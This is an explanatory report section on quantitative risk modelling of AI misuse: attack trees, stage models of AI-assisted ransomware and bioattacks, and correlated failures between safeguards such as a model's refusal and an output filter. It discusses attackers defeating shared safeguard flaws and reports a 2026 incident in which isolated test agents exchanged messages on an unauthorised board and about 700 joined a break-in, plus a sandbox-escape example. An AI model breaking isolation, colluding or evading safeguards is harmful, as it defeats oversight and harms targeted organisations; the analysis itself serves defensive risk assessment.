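*ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon Web Services in which AI agents read an application's source code, list threats and draw a tree for each. For seven sample applications, the system produced an average of 12 threats and 240 attack steps per application, or about 20 steps per tree. It then matched the steps to a catalogue of known attack techniques.

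A panel of language models rated the threats, trees and suggested countermeasures between 0.63 and 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, but rated only 29 percent of the matches to the catalogue as defensible. A single request to the same underlying model produced individual items of at least equal quality, and 63 percent of its matches were defensible. The full system covered more threats and gave its trees a more consistent structure. Leo and colleagues blame the poor matching on a separate text-comparison model, not on the agents that draw the trees.

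The raters mostly agreed with one another, but this is weak evidence that the trees are correct, because language models can share blind spots. Comparing the trees with ones made by human experts would be a better test. *Towards the generation of hierarchical attack models from cybersecurity vulnerabilities* (2024) describes such a comparison for ChatGPT and calls the model too general-purpose for the job, but models have improved greatly since. Leo and colleagues do not claim that their trees are formally sound, and they require experts to review the trees before use.

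Reviewers need to look for missing routes even when the overall result seems right. If a draft tree for the hosted model left out "obtain a copy", the best attack would still have a probability of 0.002, so nobody would notice the omission from the result. The company might then build a perfect filter and wrongly conclude that misuse was impossible.

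## Stage models of AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks

An attack tree like the hosted model's describes one system, and someone who wants to know how much damage AI adds to ransomware attacks on small companies in general can't draw a separate tree for every company's network. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) considered attack trees for this purpose but chose a stage model instead. They rejected attack trees because no single network represents the rest, data on particular networks are scarce, and experts would have had to estimate too many probabilities. A stage model describes an attack as a series of steps that must all succeed. It is one path through an event tree, the one on which the attacker succeeds at every branch point.

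### The Cyber Kill Chain and ATT&CK

The best-known stage model in computer security is the Cyber Kill Chain, which Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the defence company Lockheed Martin published in 2011. It has seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponisation, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. The attacker must complete all seven, so the chain is an AND gate, and a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one stage.

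The Kill Chain also helps analysts find the stages that require the most resources from an attacker. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Rodriguez and colleagues that used the Kill Chain and more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI to choose representative attacks. Experts then estimated the resources that each step takes. The researchers defined a bottleneck as any step that took at least 10 percent of the total, and measured how much AI reduces the resources needed for those steps.

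ATT&CK, a catalogue kept by the American non-profit MITRE, divides attacks more finely. It has 14 tactics, or attacker goals: reconnaissance, resource development, initial access, execution, persistence, privilege escalation, defence evasion, credential access, discovery, lateral movement, collection, command and control, exfiltration, and impact. Under each tactic, MITRE lists the techniques attackers use to achieve it. Murray and colleagues chose ATT&CK over the Kill Chain because its longer list can describe both a hobbyist's short attack and a state's long operation.

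Attackers may skip ATT&CK tactics, change their order or return to one several times, so ATT&CK is not itself a chain. To make it one, Murray and colleagues kept only the tactics whose failure would end the attack, and gave each a single probability that covers all its uses. Their ransomware model leaves out persistence (keeping a foothold in the network) because attackers who finish quickly may not need it. It also leaves out defence evasion, because an attacker's skill at hiding already affects the probabilities of the other steps and a separate step would count the same obstacle twice.

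When a tactic has several techniques, the analyst joins them with one of three rules. AND and OR work as they do in a fault tree. CHOICE applies when the attacker needs only one technique to work but can try only one. In the earlier example of an attacker with three routes, CHOICE gives a 0.30 chance of success, from trying the best route, and OR gives a 0.50 chance, from trying all three.

### Nine attacks and four factors

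Murray and colleagues, from the AI risk organisation SaferAI and several other institutions, built nine models with help from security experts. They graded attackers on a RAND Corporation scale that runs from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states).

| Attacker | Attack | Target |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Email fraud | Businesses |
| OC2 | Data theft with purchased passwords | Businesses |
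| OC2 | Theft and sale of login details | Businesses |
| OC3 | Flooding a service with traffic | Businesses |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Small companies |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Large companies |
| OC4 | Sabotage | Small infrastructure sites |
| OC4 | Sabotage | Large infrastructure sites |
| OC5 | Espionage | Government and defence |

They favoured attacks that are common and realistic, and kept only those in which they expected AI to make more than a negligible difference. The nine attacks are therefore a poor sample for judging whether AI helps attackers in general.

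Each model calculates the expected damage per year in US dollars from four factors:

**Expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success**

The four factors separate different kinds of uplift. AI might bring in new attackers, let existing ones attack more often, make each attack more likely to succeed, or make successful attacks more damaging.

In the model of ransomware attacks on small companies, criminals steal a company's data, encrypt its files and demand payment. The analysts first estimated the probabilities for attackers who get no useful help from AI:

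| Step | Most likely value | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 0.60 | 0.25–0.90 |
| Execution (running the attacker's code) | 0.50 | 0.20–0.90 |
| Privilege escalation (gaining administrator rights) | 0.70 | 0.25–0.90 |
| Discovery (finding valuable systems) | 0.85 | 0.70–0.95 |
| Lateral movement (reaching other machines) | 0.65 | 0.50–0.80 |
| Collection | 0.90 | 0.75–0.95 |
| Command and control | 0.90 | 0.80–1.00 |
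| Exfiltration (getting the data out) | 0.85 | 0.70–0.90 |
| Impact (encrypting the files) | 0.80 | 0.60–0.90 |

The most likely values multiply to a 0.064 probability that an attempt succeeds. The model assumes that 10 criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year, so about 128 succeed. Each successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery, since only about 30 percent of victims pay the ransom. The total is about $102 million a year.

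This total is much less certain than it looks. An attack's probability of success would be 0.001 if every step took the lowest value in its range and 0.43 if every step took the highest. Neither extreme is likely, but the ranges for single steps are wide because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often hide attacks.

Two of the three estimates behind the figure of 200 attempts assume a higher technical success rate than the model uses. Murray and colleagues weighed estimates of 150, based on the work a group could handle; 350, based on past successes per criminal; and 400, based on the assumption that a group needs about one ransom a month to stay motivated. The last two assume that about 10 percent of attempts succeed technically. At the model's own rate of 6.4 percent, they become about 550 and 625, which are above the 500 that the model treats as the upper end of the range.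 Using either would roughly triple the baseline damage.

Murray and colleagues checked their model by scaling its ransoms up to about 3,000 criminals, their guess at how many are in the business. This gave $600 million a year, not far from the $813 million that the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis reported for 2024. The match is encouraging, but it depends on the guessed number of criminals, and it could also occur if two factors in the estimate were wrong in opposite directions.

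### From a benchmark score to a probability

Murray and colleagues then estimated how the four factors change when attackers use AI. Nobody has measured this directly for most steps, so they used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks for AI models. Cybench has 40 tasks from security competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. The analysts ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty, then asked what each factor would be if attackers had an AI that could solve every task up to a given difficulty.

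Earlier in the year, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues had tried this on one step of an attack in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). In their scenario, a criminal group sends targeted fraudulent emails (spear phishing) to a large American company, gets in, installs malware (harmful software), and steals data or money. The experts estimated only the probability that the group successfully makes and deploys the malware, given that the spear phishing has worked.

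Professional forecasters had put this probability at 25 percent without AI. In a two-hour online workshop, the experts looked at five Cybench tasks of increasing difficulty. The easiest had taken the fastest human team 7 minutes and the hardest 330 minutes. For each task, each expert wrote down a probability, discussed it with a small group and revised it. The combined estimates were 30 to 35 percent with the models of early 2025, and 40 to 65 percent with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. If nothing else in the attack changed, the whole attack would be 1.2 to 1.4 times as likely to succeed with the early 2025 models as without AI, and 1.6 to 2.6 times as likely with the more capable model.

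The two discussion groups disagreed. For a task that had taken the fastest team 244 minutes, the three experts who answered in one group settled on 55, 60 and 60 percent, while the two who answered in the other both settled on 33 percent. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model this capable would help them a lot. The second thought that competition tasks are isolated puzzles, whereas making real malware means handling many connected problems at once. More competition tasks would not settle this dispute. Murray and colleagues recommend uplift studies, which compare how well people do a realistic task with and without AI.

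A disagreement of this size matters more when an attack has many steps. The groups' averages for that task, 58 and 33 percent, differ by a factor of about 1.8. If the groups differed by the same factor on each of five steps, their estimates for the whole attack would differ by a factor of about 17.

The workshop was also small and rushed. The experts had 15 minutes per task. Only seven answered every question, and two of those seven turned out to have misunderstood what was being asked. Some felt pushed to raise their estimate each time because the tasks came in order of difficulty. One expert instead lowered an estimate from 45 to 40 percent for a task that had taken the fastest team three times as long as the one before, because the expert thought it was tedious rather than hard.

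For the ransomware model, Murray and colleagues used a longer process. They approached 43 security experts, nine of whom agreed to take part. Ten factors needed estimates at five levels of AI capability, so each expert gave 50 best guesses, each with a plausible range. The experts then discussed their reasons and gave a second set. (The analysts left out steps that already succeeded at least 85 percent of the time.)

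The experts varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. One would expect experts to give wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, but the correlation between range width and this distance was 0.8 for one expert and only 0.08 for another. One expert's estimate was a third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer at all five levels.

Some of the links to benchmarks are also weak. The analysts linked Cybench to the chance that a victim pays, because Cybench includes cryptography tasks and strong encryption may put pressure on a victim. They admit that neither benchmark fits this factor well. Neither benchmark measures how well a model deceives people, which is the main skill in email fraud.

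### Simulated experts

Human experts estimated the values for only the ransomware model for small companies. For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different security experts. They tested this method by comparing its answers on the ransomware model with those of the human experts. Its probabilities for single steps were within 6 percent of the human ones on average and always within 15 percent. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70 percent lower.

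Errors in quantities multiply too. If the simulated experts' estimates of attackers, attempts and damage are each half the true value, the estimated total is one-eighth of the true total. For the ransomware model, the human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in risk from AI than the simulated experts' did, in places more than ten times as large. The simulated experts may be wrong, or the human experts may overrate AI, and there is not yet a record of real attacks to check them against. Murray and colleagues think the simulated totals may be systematically too low.

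### From separate estimates to one distribution

Every estimate comes with a range, so the model has to combine ranges as well as best guesses. For each factor, the analysts fit a curve to an expert's best guess and plausible limits. They use a beta distribution for probabilities, because it cannot go below 0 or above 1. For quantities they use a related curve called PERT, whose mean depends on the lowest value a, the most likely value m and the highest value b:

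**mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6**

A computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves and multiplies the values. It repeats this 100,000 times. Because each draw uses only one expert, an optimist's values are never multiplied by a pessimist's. The simulation of loss of control described earlier drew every input separately, which made its range too narrow.

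Multiplying the best guesses would give a misleading answer. With late-2025 AI, the simulated experts' most likely values for the nine steps multiply to 0.11, but the most common result in the simulation is 0.016, because a few low draws are enough to make the product of nine values very small.

Murray and colleagues also asked the experts to condition each step only on the step just before it, although the general rule for a chain conditions each step on all the earlier ones. This shortcut gives the right answer if the experts take success at one step to mean that the attacker has passed every earlier step too. Otherwise it can leave out some of the correlation between steps.

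### Results for late-2025 AI and beyond

Murray and colleagues ran every model at two levels of AI capability. The first matches the best benchmark results they had in October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 percent of Cybench and an OpenAI coding agent solved 12.5 percent of BountyBench. The second is a "saturated" level, at which AI reliably solves the tasks in both benchmarks. AI models have improved considerably since then, so the first level is below the current state of the art.

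For ransomware attacks on small companies, these are the simulated experts' most likely values next to the baseline:

| Factor | No useful AI | Late-2025 AI | Saturated AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Initial access | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Execution | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Privilege escalation | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Lateral movement | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
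| Impact | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Victim pays | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Recovery cost | $0.65 million | $0.70 million | $0.76 million |

No single change is large. The most common simulated total is $103 million a year with late-2025 AI and $196 million with saturated AI. The ranges are wide, running from $9 million to $1.7 billion in the first case and from $30 million to $2.9 billion in the second. The $102 million baseline is a product of best guesses, whereas the $103 million is the peak of a simulated distribution, so the small difference between them does not measure how much AI adds.

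The most common simulated probability that an attack succeeds rises from 0.016 to 0.044 between the two levels of AI, although the most likely values for the steps barely change. Much of the rise comes from the low ends of the steps' ranges. The low end for execution, for example, rises from 0.10 to 0.23. The simulated experts became more confident that AI would help at least a little, so the simulation draws many fewer very low values.

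Late-2025 AI raises the expected damage in seven of the nine models, most of all in email fraud, where it can write personalised messages and gather information about victims. It lowers the expected damage in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools could slow down or mislead skilled attackers. Part of the decrease is also an artefact of how the experts gave their ranges.

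As an invented example, suppose the baseline estimate of damage has a most likely value of 10 and a plausible range from 0 to 100. Its PERT mean is (0 + 40 + 100) / 6, or about 23. A simulated expert thinks AI raises the most likely value to 12, but gives a range of only 8 to 16, so the mean is now 12. Although the expert thinks AI makes things worse, the expected damage falls by about half because the new range leaves out the long upper tail.

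Murray and colleagues compared the logarithms of the factors' increases to see which ones drive the change. If AI doubles the number of attempts and quadruples the chance of success, for example, damage rises eightfold, or three doublings. One doubling comes from attempts and two from success, so attempts get one-third of the credit and success two-thirds. No factor is the largest in all nine models, and attempts per attacker is never the largest. Among the steps, initial access, execution and impact gain the most overall, followed by lateral movement and privilege escalation, but the pattern differs from model to model.

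The paired models were meant to show whether AI lets attackers move up to larger targets. For ransomware it hardly does, since AI increases the number of groups attacking small companies but leaves the number attacking large ones about the same. The infrastructure results are mixed. With AI, more attackers go after large sites, but successful attacks grow faster at small ones. A ratio to the baseline cannot describe an attack that nobody carries out today, such as amateurs sabotaging a uranium plant, because the baseline is zero.

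Murray and colleagues hold the victims' defences fixed in all these results because they think attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. The figures for saturated AI therefore describe future attackers against today's defences. The researchers advise against using any of the exact numbers for decisions and consider the models more useful for comparing risks and finding where experts disagree.

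An alternative is to ask experts directly about the total damage. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, does this for worms, programs that spread between computers by themselves. If AI that can build such worms were widely available, the experts' median probability of at least one attack causing $10 billion in damage in 2026 would roughly triple. Their median for total expected damage would rise two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. Experts answering such a question can allow for better defences or for more criminals adopting a profitable attack, which the fixed product leaves out. But if two experts disagree about the total, their answers alone don't show which step they disagree about. This survey, too, had a small sample.

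### Retries and hard steps

A stage model can also underestimate an attack's chance of success by treating each step as a single try. Suppose an attack has five steps that each succeed with probability 0.5, so the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.5⁵, or 0.03. If the attacker can try each step up to three times, and the tries are independent, each step succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, and the whole attack with probability 0.875⁵, or 0.51.

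An attacker's chance of success depends on where the retries happen. An attacker who has to restart from the first step after every failure, and gets three full runs, succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − 0.03125)³, or about 0.09. He would need 23 full runs to match the 0.51. A defender who can completely remove an intruder from the network, forcing him to start over, therefore greatly reduces the chance of a successful attack, even without making any single step harder.

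Detection limits retries as well. If each failed try has a 30 percent chance of alerting the defender and ending the attack, the five-step attack with up to three tries per step succeeds with probability 0.22 instead of 0.51. More tries also add little if they fail for a shared reason, for example because the target has fixed the flaw that the attacker keeps trying to use.

The ransomware model includes retries in two places. Restarting the whole attack counts towards the 200 attempts per year. The single probability that an expert gives for each step covers retries within that step, so the expert has to imagine how often an attacker would try and how the odds of success would change each time. AI could change both, since an automated attacker can repeat a step at any hour with little effort. If an expert overlooks this, the model will understate uplift even when the estimate for a single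 try is right.

Benchmarks have the same ambiguity. Experts in the spear-phishing study asked whether the AI could solve a task once or every time, and whether it had one try or several. A model that solves a task half the time has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in five independent tries.

Getting help from the AI is a step that an attacker can retry. Murray and colleagues assume that every attacker has full access to the AI's abilities, because people can still get round the safeguards of the best models. They suggest adding a probability of access to the formula as safeguards improve. In the hosted-model example, each attempt through the hosted route succeeds with probability 0.002. If an attacker makes 1,000 independent attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.86. If the company permanently blocks the attacker after ten attempts, the probability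 is 0.02. Assuming full access is therefore nearly right for an attacker who can keep trying, but far too pessimistic for one who is blocked early.

A very hard step benefits least from retries and also limits what AI can achieve elsewhere in the chain. The simulated experts pointed to such a step in the model of sabotage at large infrastructure sites. They thought that late-2025 AI could not yet help much with sophisticated exploits, but that an AI able to solve every benchmark task probably could. The estimated risk may therefore stay low for some time and then rise quickly once AI can do the hard step.

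### Biological attacks

Published evaluations of biological risk use stages too. OpenAI's system card for its o1 model, a report on the model's safety tests, sorts its biological-risk questions into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The spear-phishing study's objection applies to these scores, which measure capabilities and not the probability that an attacker would pass each stage.

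A biological chain is harder to quantify than a ransomware one because there are few attacks to learn from. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of recent attacks does set an upper bound on their probability. But the bound is loose. If 30 years pass without a certain kind of attack, an analyst can say with 95 percent confidence only that its yearly probability was below about 10 percent. Those years also provide little evidence about a future in which attackers have much better AI.

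Righetti, in work partly written with Halstead, has estimated how specific test results would change the risk. For example, a test might find that AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. The work then estimates how much this increase would raise the probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. The answer depends heavily on the starting share, because a rise from 5 to 15 percent triples the number of people with the ability, while a rise from 50 to 60 percent adds only a fifth. Most of those people would never attempt an attack, so the estimate must also include the probability that somebody wants to.

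A single hard stage limits an attack's overall chance of success, but AI can still raise that chance by making the other stages easier. Suppose an attacker passes each of four stages with probability 0.6 and a fifth with probability 0.02. The whole attack then succeeds with probability 0.0026. If AI raises the probability of passing each of the four easier stages to 0.9 but doesn't help with the fifth, the attack succeeds with probability 0.013. This is about five times as high, so 100 such attempts would produce 1.3 successes on average instead of 0.26. The probability can't exceed 0.02 unless the hard stage also gets easier.

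## Failures that share a model or another common cause

If the company built the output filter from the same language model that answers customers, a single way of disguising a harmful request is especially likely to defeat both the model's refusal and the filter. Engineers can account for this in the calculation by adding a correlation between the two failures or a new basic event for their shared cause.

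### Correlation and the beta factor

The correlation ρ between two events is 0 if they are independent and rises towards 1 as they increasingly happen together. If the events have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the probability that both happen is:

**P(both) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))**

The first term is the joint probability if the events were independent, and the second corrects for correlation. R and F each have a probability of 0.1, so the square root is 0.09 and the joint probability is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. A correlation of 0.11 doubles the joint probability, from 0.01 to about 0.02. Two events with different probabilities can't have a correlation of 1, because they can't happen together more often than the rarer one happens. For R at 0.1 and M at 0.2, the highest possible correlation is 0.67.

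The beta-factor model describes the link as a cause instead. The factor β is the share of each component's failures that come from a cause that disables all the components at once. If a component fails with probability p, the shared cause has probability βp. Suppose a fifth of the failures of both refusal and the filter come from one flaw, so β is 0.2 and the flaw has probability 0.02. Each safeguard must then fail for its own reasons with probability 0.0816 to keep its total at 0.1, since 1 − (0.98 × 0.9184) = 0.1. The hosted branch of the fault tree becomes:

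```
Attack through the hosted model succeeds           0.0053
└── AND
    ├── Refusal and filter both fail               0.0265
    │   └── OR
    │       ├── C: shared flaw                     0.02
    │       └── AND
    │           ├── R′: refusal fails separately   0.0816
    │           └── F′: filter misses separately   0.0816
    └── M: account monitoring acts too late        0.2
```

The probability that both safeguards fail together is now 0.0265 instead of 0.01, although each is as reliable as before. With the unprotected copy included, the company should expect 6.3 successes a year instead of 3.0. The minimal cut sets are now {C, M}, {R′, F′, M} and {W}, and {C, M} accounts for almost two-thirds of the risk.

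The new cut set also reduces the benefit of improving the filter. In the original tree, a perfect filter cut the expected successes from 3.0 to 1.0. If the company now removes every filter failure except the shared flaw, expected successes fall only from 6.3 to 5.0. Adding more filters with the same flaw has the same limit, because the layers together can never fail less often than the flaw occurs.

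Attackers make this worse. The 0.02 applies to people who run into the flaw by chance, but an attacker who has learned how to trigger it can do so every time. Only monitoring can then stop the attack, and about 201 of 1,000 such attempts succeed.

### Programs written separately

Components can share a flaw even if the people who built them never met. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the idea behind N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and the versions vote on each answer. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote, separately, a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the individual versions were extremely reliable,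 but several failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They tried 69 combinations of agent system, language model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed a screening of 200 tests and were then run on a million more. At least two programs failed on 429 of those tests, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Among pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, 55 percent failed on exactly the same tests, not much less than the 65 percent for pairs from the same system.

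Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. The program has to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points form a flat triangle, a smaller circle can contain them. The mistake is a natural one, so the agents could all make it without communicating.

Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 tests on average, while a majority vote among three failed 131. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed about 0.3 tests on average. (The 115 expected coincidences, spread over 1,128 pairs of programs, come to about 0.1 per pair, and a group of three contains three pairs.) Voting therefore removed about two-thirds of the failures, whereas with independent failures it would have removed nearly all of them.

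*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shortfall in a broader study of twelve models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24 percent of the possible improvement. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. The programs also failed together more often on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. This is a problem for safeguards because attackers deliberately look for unusual inputs.

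Failures can be correlated without a definite flaw if some inputs are harder than others. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies Eckhardt and Lee's model of this effect to AI systems that write, defend and test software. The probability that a fault gets past two checks is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance of those rates across inputs, which is positive when both checks tend to fail on the same inputs.

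For example, suppose half of all misuse attempts are plain and half are disguised. Refusal and the filter each fail on 2 percent of the plain attempts and 18 percent of the disguised ones, so each fails on 10 percent overall. Even if they fail independently within each group, the probability that both fail is (0.02² + 0.18²) / 2 = 0.0164, not the 0.01 obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates. The company could remove this error by drawing separate trees for plain and disguised attempts.

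### Errors that language models share

A filter bought from another developer may still share flaws with a company's own model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' wrong answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests, one with 349 models and the other with 71. On the smaller one, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guesses. On the larger one, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and another from the company Writer agreed on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

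Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would choose the same wrong answer more often than random guessing predicts. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline, based on how often wrong answers from other models coincide on the same question. These figures measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, but an AND gate in a fault tree requires the probability that both are wrong.

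*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured the correlation used in the formula above. Across 15 models and a mixture of tests, it averaged 0.53 for models of the same family and 0.46 for models of different families. On a harder test, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38. Changing supplier therefore reduced the correlation only slightly. If refusal and the filter had a correlation of 0.46, both would fail with probability 0.051, and about 11 of 1,000 misuse attempts would succeed instead of 3. The tests used exam questions, which are a poor substitute for attacks on safeguards, so the company would need to measure the correlation for its own system.

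Later studies disagree about how general the problem is:

- **Forecasting.** *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. For human forecasters it gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3.
- **Rough numerical estimates.** *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.83 among 15 small models, or about 0.65 with methods that extreme values distort less. Models of the same family were not clearly more alike than others.
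- **Law.** In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models got 84 percent of the questions right, less than the 91 percent of the best single model. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98 percent of them.
- **A counterexample.** *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) finds an average correlation of 0.90 within a group of eight models over 62 tasks, but only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini.

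The forecasting result and the counterexample both include versions of Claude and Gemini, so the contrast between them suggests that correlation depends on the task as well as the models. A company can't use one correlation figure for a pair of suppliers across all tasks.

Similarity may also grow as models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that two independent models with 90 percent accuracy are both right or both wrong on 82 percent of questions, simply because both are usually right. They therefore measure how much agreement exceeds the level expected by chance, as a share of the largest possible excess:

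**similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Their version uses the probability each model gives to every answer and counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The study covers only multiple-choice questions and doesn't establish why the mistakes are more similar.

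These results matter when one model checks another. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge written answers and found that each gave higher scores to models similar to itself, even after allowing for accuracy. One reason, according to Kim and colleagues, is that a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. An output filter built from a similar model could likewise pass harmful answers because it misses the same harm that the first model missed.

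### When three or more safeguards fail together

Correlations between pairs of safeguards don't determine the probability that three or more fail at once. Suppose safeguards A and B each fail half the time, independently, and a third safeguard, C, fails exactly when A and B both work or both fail. C also fails half the time, and every pair of safeguards is independent, so all the correlations are 0. But C fails whenever A and B both fail, so all three fail together with probability 0.25, not the 0.125 obtained by multiplying their individual failure probabilities. If C instead fails exactly when only one of A and B fails, the correlations are still 0, but all three can never fail together.

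A common way to fill this gap is to assume that a single hidden factor, such as question difficulty, affects every model. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) represents each model's tendency to err as √ρ times a shared random term plus √(1 − ρ) times a term specific to that model, and counts an error when the sum crosses a threshold. Here ρ is the correlation between two models' hidden tendencies, and it is usually higher than the correlation between their errors.

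Chen tested this assumption on 67 models and 330 mathematics questions. The fitted statistical model predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.1 percent of the questions, and a version that used every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3 percent. They all failed on 5.2 percent. That is only 17 questions, and an incorrect answer key would also make every model look wrong. Still, the result is consistent with the beta-factor model, in which some causes make every layer fail at once, so adding layers doesn't help against them.

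### Safety methods with the same weak points

The same problem affects plans to make AI systems safe by training them with several methods. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten methods that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, all ten fail with probability 10⁻¹⁰, but if they are perfectly correlated, the probability is still 0.1. Even a β of 0.2 raises the probability from 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.02, which is twice that of a single method that fails with probability 0.01.

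Dung and Mai examined which of seven conditions could make each of seven methods fail. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is vulnerable to five of the conditions, including extreme or sudden advances in capability, early deceptive alignment, and tasks that are as hard to check as to perform. Two related methods, which train a model on feedback from another AI or from a weaker supervisor, are vulnerable to the same five and also to collusion between AI systems. Advances in capability affect the three methods differently. Human feedback fails once a model is too capable for people to judge its answers, whereas the other two may fail if capability jumps suddenly. Because all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, a developer who uses them together has much less protection than three independent methods would give.

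Other combinations of methods share fewer weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, which could expose a deceptive model. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly, so it doesn't depend on a judge being able to evaluate the answers. According to Dung and Mai, each covers most of the other's weaknesses. Six of the seven methods, including these two, don't protect against a model that behaves well in training but generalises badly afterwards.

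This analysis is based on judgment rather than experiments, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. In their table, they mark iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. A shared weakness also doesn't give a value for β, because nobody knows how probable each condition is. The comparison is more useful for finding basic events that should appear in several branches of a tree.

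### Shared suppliers and evaluators

Companies often try to make a check independent by having a separate organisation do it. Ghanem argues that this no longer guarantees independence. A widely used standard for verifying software, IEEE 1012, requires the verifier to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. A developer and a verifier can meet all three requirements and still use the same AI model.

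Ghanem notes that two AI systems may share training data, model lineage, the vendor's training methods, and tools or prompts. Buying the second system from a different vendor changes the training methods and perhaps the lineage, but both models may still have learned from the same public text. For the kinds of fault it covers, a fixed rule or mathematical proof doesn't share the models' blind spots. Ghanem presents it as a hypothesis that AI builders, defenders and testers all fail together, because nobody has yet measured this across the three roles.

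People and firms can also be the common cause. In 2026, test incidents at both Meta and Google involved the same contractor. That alone doesn't prove a common cause, because a contractor that works for many developers will appear in many of their incidents. But an analyst who gave each company's testing its own basic event would miss the possibility that one mistake by the contractor affects both. The tree should show the contractor's work as one event that feeds into both branches.

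### Agents that communicate

Copies of a model share weights, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. If they can also exchange information, a method that works for one copy can spread to the rest. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

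Communication between agents affects the scale of a failure more than the chance that one begins. Suppose 100 agents work in separate sandboxes, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of finding a way out. The probability that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63, and on average one agent escapes. If an agent that finds a way out tells the others and they all use it, the probability of at least one escape is still 0.63, but the average number of escapes rises to 63. A fault tree whose top event is "an agent escapes" therefore has the same top-event probability in both cases. To analyze the risk of a coordinated attack, an analyst needs a different top event, with the failure of isolation as one of its causes.

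### One capability behind several attack steps

Shared causes can help an attacker's steps succeed together, just as they can make safeguards fail together. Jackson and colleagues expect an AI model that is good at making malware to also be good at avoiding detection, because capabilities tend to rise together. Treating the two steps as independent then underestimates the attacker's chance of completing both.

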